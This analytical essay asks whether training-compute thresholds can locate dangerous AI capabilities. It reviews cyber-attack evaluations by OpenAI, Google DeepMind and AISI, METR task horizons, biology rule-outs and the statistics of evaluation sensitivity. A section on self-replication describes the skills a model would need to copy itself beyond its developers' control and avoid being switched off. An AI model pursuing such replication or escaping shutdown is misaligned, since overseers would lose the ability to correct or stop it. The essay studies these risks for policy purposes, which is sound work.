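A general threshold with a lower one for biology models works better than a single threshold, but the lower one needs a rule about training data. That rule removes one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, because a cloud company can't tell from chip-hours whether a model was trained on proteins or ordinary text. The lower threshold also covers runs that are much easier to miss. At 35 percent utilisation, 125 A100 chips would perform 10²³ FLOP in about twelve weeks. That would cost about $70,000, scaling from Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, or several hundred thousand dollars based on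 Epoch's higher estimate for biology runs. Universities produce most of the published biology models, so enforcement would mean inspecting many small academic clusters.

A rule could avoid the problem with "primarily" by counting the compute spent on biological sequences, whatever their share of the data. The general model in the example above would then count as 10²⁴ FLOP of biological training. The rule would still not cover an agent that operates a separate biology model. If a general model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP operates a copy of Evo 2, their combined training compute is only 4.5 percent more than the general model's alone, and neither developer needs to have done more than release its own model.

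The lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP makes more sense as a trigger for reporting, which is how the 2023 order used it, than as a ban. A reviewer could then ask which organisms' sequences a developer plans to include in the training data and whether it will publish the weights. Evo 2's results suggest that those two answers are better indicators of a biology model's danger than its FLOP count.

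## At what compute did cyber-attack and autonomy capabilities appear?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have published a dated series of results on the cyber-attack and autonomy capabilities of general models, but few of the models released in 2026 have a published compute estimate. By contrast, researchers know roughly how much compute the largest biological design models took to train, but hardly anyone has tested how much those models would help an attacker.

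### OpenAI's cyber determinations

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for exploitable flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

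In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High in cyber but treated it as High in biology. It did about as well as o3 on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which a model proves success by retrieving a hidden string. OpenAI also had it attack two simulated networks. It failed on both, even with a rough plan, and succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution code.

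| Model and release | OpenAI's cyber determination | Simulated networks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Below High | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Below High | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, late 2025 | Below High | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High as a precaution | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical, threshold met | OpenAI relied on other tests |

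For the results out of 15, OpenAI counted a network as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a network called Online Retailer, whereas in July no model had solved a network of that name, even with hints.

OpenAI used three kinds of test to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, and every earlier model had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level hacking puzzles, and it scored 90 percent to its predecessor's 87 on a benchmark of flaws in web applications. Most of the improvement came on the third kind of test, simulated networks. OpenAI pointed out that these networks had no defenders watching and were tidier than a real company's, so a model could do well on all three tests and still not be High. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could no longer rule out that the model was.

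Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, show less of a jump. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 percent of network-attack attempts, compared with 68 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In vulnerability research, GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than both. It solved none of the challenges in a harder set built around multi-stage attacks. On these tests, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber was about level with models OpenAI had placed below High a few months earlier.

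The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is stronger. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI suspected some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

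OpenAI's 2025 biological determinations and its cyber determination for GPT-5.3-Codex were all precautionary, but it asserted that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A Critical model is presumably also High, so the High capability appeared somewhere between GPT-5.2-Codex and Astra, which are about nine months apart. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

### Google's cyber alert

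Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber. Google defines the critical capability level above that threshold as helping with high-impact cyber-attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the clearest numbers. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Each challenge tests one step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, and counted as solved if any of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded. Google had expected these challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 more that simulate whole attacks from reconnaissance onwards. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from end to end. Google therefore concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

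Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but, like that model, did not reach the critical level. Google released it in the same month that OpenAI first treated a model as High. OpenAI asks whether a model could automate certain kinds of work, while Google asks how much harm would follow, so a model could be High by OpenAI's definition and still be below Google's critical level. The two companies' decisions therefore don't necessarily mean that OpenAI's model was more dangerous.

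Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro. If the two share a pre-trained model, the gain in cyber ability came from post-training, and total training compute may have risen only a little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model over the alert threshold, the only compute estimate is Epoch AI's rough lower bound of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Google's determinations have also changed along with its framework. In August 2025 Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached a biological capability level, but it has since concluded that the model had not. Under the framework's third version, from September 2025, Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach even the biological alert threshold, which Google says it had recalibrated to real-world harm. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels, another kind of threshold, in some domains. A researcher matching Google's alerts to compute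 would have to split the series at each revision.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI tests models from several developers on the same simulated networks, so its results don't depend on any company's definition of a threshold. Its best-known network, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

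AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI warns that later versions of one model can change its picture of what the best models can do. Anyone plotting Mythos Preview on a chart of capability against compute would have to choose a checkpoint, and an outsider can't tell how much training separates the two.

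The Last Ones measures skill against an easy target, so AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains and automated protection on its machines. The goal is administrative control of the research domain, and the model has to find its own way in because the designers did not plant one.

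AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt succeeded | | |
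| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run succeeded | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models ran their own experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

The conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was watching for intruders, and one important Windows protection was disabled because it did not work well in the simulation. An error in the network's router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. The National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI said that better tools, a larger budget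 or a human guide could have improved the results. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The Zero Energy results are close to the evidence needed for a compute estimate. The same testers ran two OpenAI models on the same network, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed while GPT-6 Astra passed. If OpenAI published the training compute of both, θ for this test would lie between the two models' sums of log C, a, p and e, unless Sol could have passed with more elicitation. The large difference between the results suggests that moderately better elicitation would not have been enough, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

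### Task length and the ceiling of the tests

Researchers often describe autonomy by how long a task a model can finish alone. METR gives models software tasks that human experts have also done, or whose length it has estimated. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length means human working time, and the model may take far less.

METR's time horizons have grown so quickly that forecasts soon became outdated (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

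However, the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model and had only estimated how long many of those take humans. AISI calculates that METR's horizons (at 80 percent success) have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The interval spans about 3.6 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress at that rate. The compute of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, so it grows almost eightfold in 15 months. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

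AISI's own cyber tasks have hit the same ceiling. AISI estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models from different dates comparable, but it understates what newer models can do because they gain the most from a higher limit.

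METR responded to the ceiling with new measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some measures but did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

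Some critics think the horizons exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks a computer can mark, and METR's results on judgement tasks are consistent with his explanation. The compute estimate for a cap meant to prevent models from doing "a week of autonomous work" would therefore depend heavily on whether that week was well-specified programming or ordinary research with unclear goals.

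### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be hard to switch off. AISI's RepliBench benchmark, introduced in April 2025, tests the skills this would take one at a time, such as obtaining computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models' success rate on such tasks rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent over two years. AISI cautions that these controlled tests don't establish that a model could replicate itself in real conditions. A real attempt would need all the skills in sequence, and providers might notice it.

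If replication took five separate skills and a model had an independent 60 percent chance at each, it would succeed about 8 percent of the time. A model with a 90 percent chance at each would succeed about 59 percent of the time. The ability to replicate can therefore appear rather suddenly even if the component scores rise smoothly, and it would appear at a higher level of compute than the one at which models pass most of the component tests.

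During the two-year rise from under 5 to over 60 percent, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If the models AISI tested were typical, log C increased by less than half a unit over that time, and better algorithms, post-training and tools caused most of the rise that compute does not explain.

### Thresholds for AI research

Three developers have set thresholds for models that could speed up AI development, and they define them differently. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber but ruled out High for self-improvement. The model performed about as well as its predecessors at reproducing real changes to OpenAI's code, and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI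 project by at least a day.

Google's first automation level requires a model to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost. Its first acceleration level requires evidence that AI has already sped up progress substantially compared with the past. Google monitors for both levels using five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems. Each task takes people several hours and is scored against a human-written solution. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold, even though its average score was better than that of the human solutions.

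In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own research speed. The Claude Opus 5.5 system card, from the same month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR reached a higher figure in findings published on 5 November, based on Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. Its figure is higher partly because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Cotra, commenting on the report, thought Anthropic had already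 crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The September and November findings suggest that Anthropic was near a doubling in autumn 2026, but the error bars are wide enough that the true figure could be above or below that.

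An acceleration threshold is especially hard to express in FLOP because it describes a whole company, including its staff, chips and how it uses its models. Two companies with identical models could fall on different sides of the threshold.

### Task length against training compute

One way to estimate the compute at which models reach a given level of autonomy would be to plot their time horizons against their training compute and see where the trend reaches that level. The published figures allow only a crude attempt. METR's January 2026 table gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of 60 minutes, 17 times as long. Epoch AI's central estimates of their training compute are 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of only 1.6 times. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes would imply that ten times more compute makes the time horizon about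 800,000 times longer, which is absurd. With the top of Epoch's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the horizon would become about 66 times longer. At the bottom of the range, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less compute than GPT-4, so the slope is negative.

Fitting the line to many models would reduce the noise, but it would not show that compute lengthens horizons. Horizons and the compute of the largest training runs have both grown steadily, so they would correlate closely even if compute had no effect. The slope would also depend on the period chosen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times for METR's horizon of about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. If the compute of the largest runs grew fivefold a year throughout, each tenfold increase in compute coincided with a horizon about 6 times longer over the whole period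 and about 15 times longer in 2025. Extrapolating the two slopes to a one-month horizon, for example, would give quite different FLOP figures.

Comparing models of the same date avoids this problem, but the evidence is mixed. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that very large training runs and much more reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. By then developers had finished several runs much bigger than GPT-4, and he saw progress somewhat faster than the historical rate but no very large jumps. He had expected the effect of compute to show up on programming tasks in particular. His judgement is informal, but it is consistent with the biology results for Grok 4, which had at least eight times o3's training compute and no clear advantage.

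METR's work at Anthropic makes the relation look even less stable. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose that before October 2025 the sum of log C, a, p and e rose by 1.4 a year, half of it from a fivefold annual increase in compute. If that rate doubled to 2.8 while compute kept growing fivefold a year, the other three terms together would have to rise by 2.1 a year, three times as fast as before. A line fitted to models from 2024 and 2025 would then overstate the compute that Anthropic needs for any given level in late 2026. The even split is invented, but the line would overstate the compute for any starting split.

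### From dates to FLOP

Estimating a model's training compute from its release date requires a chain of assumptions. Epoch AI's trend, extended from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, puts the largest training run at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and 3.3 × 10²⁷ by September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. But nothing published shows that OpenAI's models were the largest runs of their month. If GPT-5.3-Codex took about as much compute as GPT-5, which very likely took less than GPT-4.5, its total was under roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the trend figure would be more than six times too high.

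The upper bound is the most compute a single site could supply, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP over nine months at the largest known data centre of autumn 2026. OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra with much less. Unless it trained across several large sites, Critical cyber capability therefore takes at most about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2026 methods.

The lower bound comes from the largest training runs of 2025. If Grok 4 lacked High or Critical cyber capability, then 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was not enough with xAI's methods of mid-2025. OpenAI's and Google's determinations don't cover Grok 4, so its lack of this capability is an assumption, but a reasonable one because OpenAI's own models stayed below High until the end of that year. GPT-6 Astra might still have needed less than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if its developer had better methods than xAI's.

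The two bounds refer to different dates, so combining them into one range requires an estimate of the progress in between. If better algorithms, post-training and elicitation together cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 from mid-2025 to September 2026, the lower bound for September 2026 would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The upper bound of 1.2 × 10²⁸ would then be 240 times higher. If the reduction were a factor of 30, the range would start below 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the estimate for GPT-4.

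The same bounds apply to the long time horizons of 2026, because the training compute of the models that set them is also undocumented. There is no lower bound for the component skills of self-replication, because models had already passed most of AISI's tests of those skills by 2025.

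## What does it prove when an evaluation rules a capability out?

A lower bound on the compute that a capability needs can come only from a model that lacks the capability. For High cyber capability, that model was Grok 4, which was only assumed to lack it. Developers have published many rule-outs, or findings that a model is below a capability threshold, and these could provide firmer lower bounds. The more likely the tests were to find the capability if the model had it, the firmer the bound.

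Statisticians call data of this kind censored, meaning that each observation gives only a limit on the quantity of interest. Suppose a researcher visits each family once to learn when infants start to walk. An infant who walks during a visit at 12 months started at 12 months or earlier, and one who can't walk yet will start later.

If the reference date and methods for the threshold θ are those of the model under test, a reliable rule-out at compute C means that θ is above log C, and a reliable positive finding means that θ is at or below log C. A developer that "cannot rule out" a capability has established neither of these.

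The training compute of the first flagged model is only an upper bound on the compute at which a capability appeared. Someone who treats it as the exact value will tend to estimate too high, because the capability may have appeared at any lower level. Since estimates of a model's training compute are also uncertain, a careful researcher would use the low end of the range for a rule-out and the high end for a positive finding. Anthropic ruled out its next biological threshold for Claude Opus 4, whose range is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that rule-out safely supports only a lower bound of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

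### How much a rule-out should change an estimate

The value of a rule-out depends on the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects a capability the model has. Suppose that before any testing, the compute needed for some capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, a range of four orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP (about 3 × 10²⁵) is 1.5 orders of magnitude above the bottom of that range, so the chance that it already has the capability is 1.5/4, or 37.5 percent.

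Now suppose that evaluators test the model and rule the capability out. If the test detects a present capability 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, there are two ways to get this result. The model has the capability and the test missed it, with probability 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075, or the model lacks it, with probability 0.625. The chance that the model has the capability anyway is

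0.075 / (0.075 + 0.625) = 10.7 percent

If the test detects the capability only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.1875 / 0.8125, or 23.1 percent. The table shows other cases.

| Published result for the model at 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP | Chance that it has the capability |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Rule-out, test detects 80% | 10.7% |
| Rule-out, test detects 50% | 23.1% |
| Rule-out, test detects 36% | 27.7% |
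| "Cannot rule out", from a cautious developer | 48.7% |
| Positive finding, no false alarms | 100% |

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds that a novice would finish the core tasks. Developers rarely publish such a figure for their own tests. It would be hard to measure, because the obvious method requires a model known to have the dangerous capability.

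I assume the cautious developer reports "cannot rule out" for 95 percent of models that have the capability and 60 percent of models that lack it. That report raises the chance that a model has the capability only from 37.5 to 48.7 percent. If a developer gave the same answer for every model, its reports would not change the estimate.

An evaluation's sensitivity makes a large difference to a compute cap. If a regulator will accept a 10 percent chance that the capability needs less compute than the cap allows, the cap would have to be 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before any test. If an evaluation with 80 percent sensitivity then rules the capability out, the cap could rise tenfold, to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 50 percent sensitivity, it could rise only to about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

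Constant sensitivity is a simplification, since a test is more likely to detect the capability in a model far past the threshold than in one that has barely crossed it. Suppose it detects the capability half the time when θ is within half an order of magnitude below the model's log C, and 95 percent of the time when θ is lower. The average sensitivity is still 80 percent, and the chance that the model has the capability despite the rule-out is still 10.7 percent, but 8.9 points of that chance now fall in the half order of magnitude just below the model. A rule-out is therefore better evidence about models much smaller than the one tested than about models nearly the same size.

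### The rule-outs of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reported one of the earliest rule-outs. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. The centre called its experiments preliminary. It could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (range 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵), so the result suggests a θ above about 25.3 for early 2023 methods, though the evidence for that bound is weak because the testers did so little elicitation.

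In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack. It recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet. The other half also had GPT-4, and the experts' version didn't refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. With groups this small, a non-significant result is compatible with no effect or a moderate one, so this rule-out is closer to those in the lower rows of the table than to the one in the first row.

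Google DeepMind's March 2024 suite was broader. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) tested the Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation, and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but did find early warning signs. On some tasks they tried to measure how badly a model had failed. When the model got stuck, a human expert could choose the best of several next steps it proposed, and the researchers counted this help in bits, with a choice among eight options counting as three bits.

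A graded failure like this is more useful for locating a threshold than an ungraded one. A model that needs three bits of help is presumably closer to θ than one that needs thirty, although nobody has a formula for converting bits of help into FLOP. Google did not disclose the training compute of the Gemini 1.0 models, so the lower bounds from its suite depend on outside estimates. The suite did not cover biology.

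These rule-outs apply only to the methods available when the models were tested. Later techniques can give an old model abilities that its testers did not find.

### From CBRN-4 to CB-2

Anthropic's longest series of rule-outs concerns a biological threshold above the one that triggered its safeguards in 2025. Older versions of its policy called this threshold CBRN-4 and defined it as the ability to substantially uplift a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The 2026 rewrite replaced it with CB-2, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The table draws on the company's system cards and the summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

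| Model and release | Threshold | Some of the evidence | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN-4 | Full set of tests | Substantially below |
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | CBRN-4 | Automated tests only | Below |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CBRN-4 | Helped experts more than earlier models, but their protocols were still not viable | Below, less clearly than Anthropic would like |
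| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CBRN-4 | People made fewer critical mistakes with it, but did not fully succeed | Below |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | CB-2 | Weaker overall than Mythos Preview, poor at tasks that need new approaches | Below |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-2 | Can significantly uplift well-resourced actors without safeguards | Below, but a much less clear judgement than before |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | CB-2 | Close to Mythos 5 on automated tests, weaker on other evidence | Below |
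| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | CB-2 | Experts found weak new ideas and poor strategic judgement | Below, with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-2 | Experts found that the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 remained | Below |

Nine rule-outs in sixteen months are weaker evidence that θ is high for this threshold than nine independent observations would be, because several depend on one another. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 explains that the policy at the time required a full assessment only for a "notably more capable" model. This meant a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, as judged by automated tests in risky domains, or one with six months of accumulated gains from fine-tuning and other elicitation. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, and Anthropic voluntarily ran a reduced set of tests, without human trials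 or expert red-teaming. A factor of four is 0.6 in the logarithmic relation, so one full assessment could cover later models up to 0.6 higher in the sum of log C, a, p and e, as long as the six-month condition had not applied.

In 2026, Anthropic also tested Claude Haiku 5.5's biological abilities with automated tests alone, and concluded that it was below CB-2 because stronger models were below it too. This reasoning is sound if the stronger models really are below CB-2. But if testers missed the capability in Mythos 5.1, the same mistake could carry over to every model that Anthropic compares with it.

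The threshold changed during the series. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, CB-2 covered models that can significantly help expert-backed teams with moderate resources make weapons capable of catastrophes far beyond COVID-19. Under version 3.3 of the policy, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The Opus 4.8 system card of May 2026 describes the new wording. A month later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card judged Mythos 5 below CB-2, while stating that the model without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the earlier April wording, that uplift might have been enough to place Mythos 5 above the threshold.

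If the new wording is stricter, the earlier rule-outs still hold under it, because a model too weak to help an expert team significantly is also too weak to replace its best specialists. But the later rule-outs give no lower bound for the earlier definition, because a model that can't replace the specialists might well help the team.

Anthropic's position on the lower threshold, CB-1, has changed much less. Anthropic writes in its summaries for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1. It treats its models as if they have the capability, but after sixteen months of flagging models it has not published a positive finding that would give an upper bound on θ.

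Even a perfect rule-out of CB-2 would not currently give a usable compute figure. Opus 4 is the only model in the table with a published range for its training compute. For the others, a rule-out would show only that CB-2 needs more compute than the model was trained with, and outsiders don't know that amount.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test can rule out a capability only while models fail it. Anthropic used six short computational biology tasks for the higher threshold, each with two cutoff scores that outside partners helped set. A score below the lower cutoff means the model clearly can't do the task, and a score above the upper cutoff means it succeeds. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 scored below the lower cutoff on four of the six tasks. The other two no longer helped rule out the capability, and Anthropic skipped tests that were already saturated.

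The tests for automating AI research became inconclusive sooner. The relevant threshold until 2026 was AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic reported that by November 2025 Opus 4.5 had just reached the scores the company had set in advance as the limit for a simple rule-out. Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could replace such a researcher. Opus 4.6 maxed out most of the automated tests, and none of the 16 researchers Anthropic surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

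Such surveys reveal weaknesses the benchmarks miss, since the employees had seen the model lose track of long projects and large codebases. But the 18 employees' errors are probably correlated, because they work at the same company, use similar tools and may all underestimate what better tools would allow. Anthropic thought that a model with very effective scaffolding (software that gives it tools and memory) might not be far from the threshold.

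Newer tests can restore some of the lost information. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent on an internal Anthropic test made from engineering problems that the company's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to substitute for its researchers would score about 85 percent. The gap of about 29 points is clear, although the 85 percent figure is a judgement.

Anthropic also had less reason to locate the AI R&D-4 threshold precisely. In the Opus 4.5 system card, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This avoids difficult decisions about borderline cases and is probably good safety practice, but it means fewer determinations will show where the threshold was.

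Biological rule-outs now depend heavily on a few people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but finds that the decision rests mostly on subjective assessments by perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review also notes that Anthropic seems to have introduced no new automated test for CB-2 after 28 May 2026, although it has released several stronger models since then.

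### Limited effort and safety margins

OpenAI's system cards warn that its evaluation results are likely to be lower bounds on ability, because stronger elicitation could bring out more. This matters when a model fails, because it means the test's sensitivity is below 100 percent by an unknown amount, but it doesn't change the bound on training compute from a model that passes.

One of Anthropic's biology tests asks a model to predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The same review estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At the review's prices of $50 for the tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist, labour alone would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The review recommends that Anthropic raise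 the model's budget or show how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score were still rising at the limit, the rule-out would partly reflect the budget.

Some testing practices make evaluations less likely to miss a capability. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, including versions without safety training, and counted the highest score any of them reached. A snapshot may show a capability that the final model would show only under better elicitation. Google ran its full biological tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and made only limited checks on the final one, which it judged not materially more capable than the earlier one.

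Google DeepMind includes a safety margin for the limits of its evaluations and threat models, and labels a model "cannot rule out" if it might have reached a critical level. A wide margin makes a developer's flags weaker evidence and its rule-outs stronger, because the developer flags many models that lack the capability and clears few that have it. In the earlier example, a model cleared by the cautious developer has a 7 percent chance of having the capability, compared with 10.7 percent for one cleared by the test with 80 percent sensitivity.

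Outsiders have no published figure for the size of the margin in terms of capability, let alone FLOP, and the margin can change. A model below Google's alert threshold is some unstated distance below the critical level. Ruling out the critical level for a model above the alert threshold, such as Gemini 3 Pro in cyber, takes a further judgement. Google was at first unable to rule out the critical level in biology for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but later did so. The model then gave a lower bound on θ where it had given none before, although its training compute had not changed.

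### Models that recognise a test

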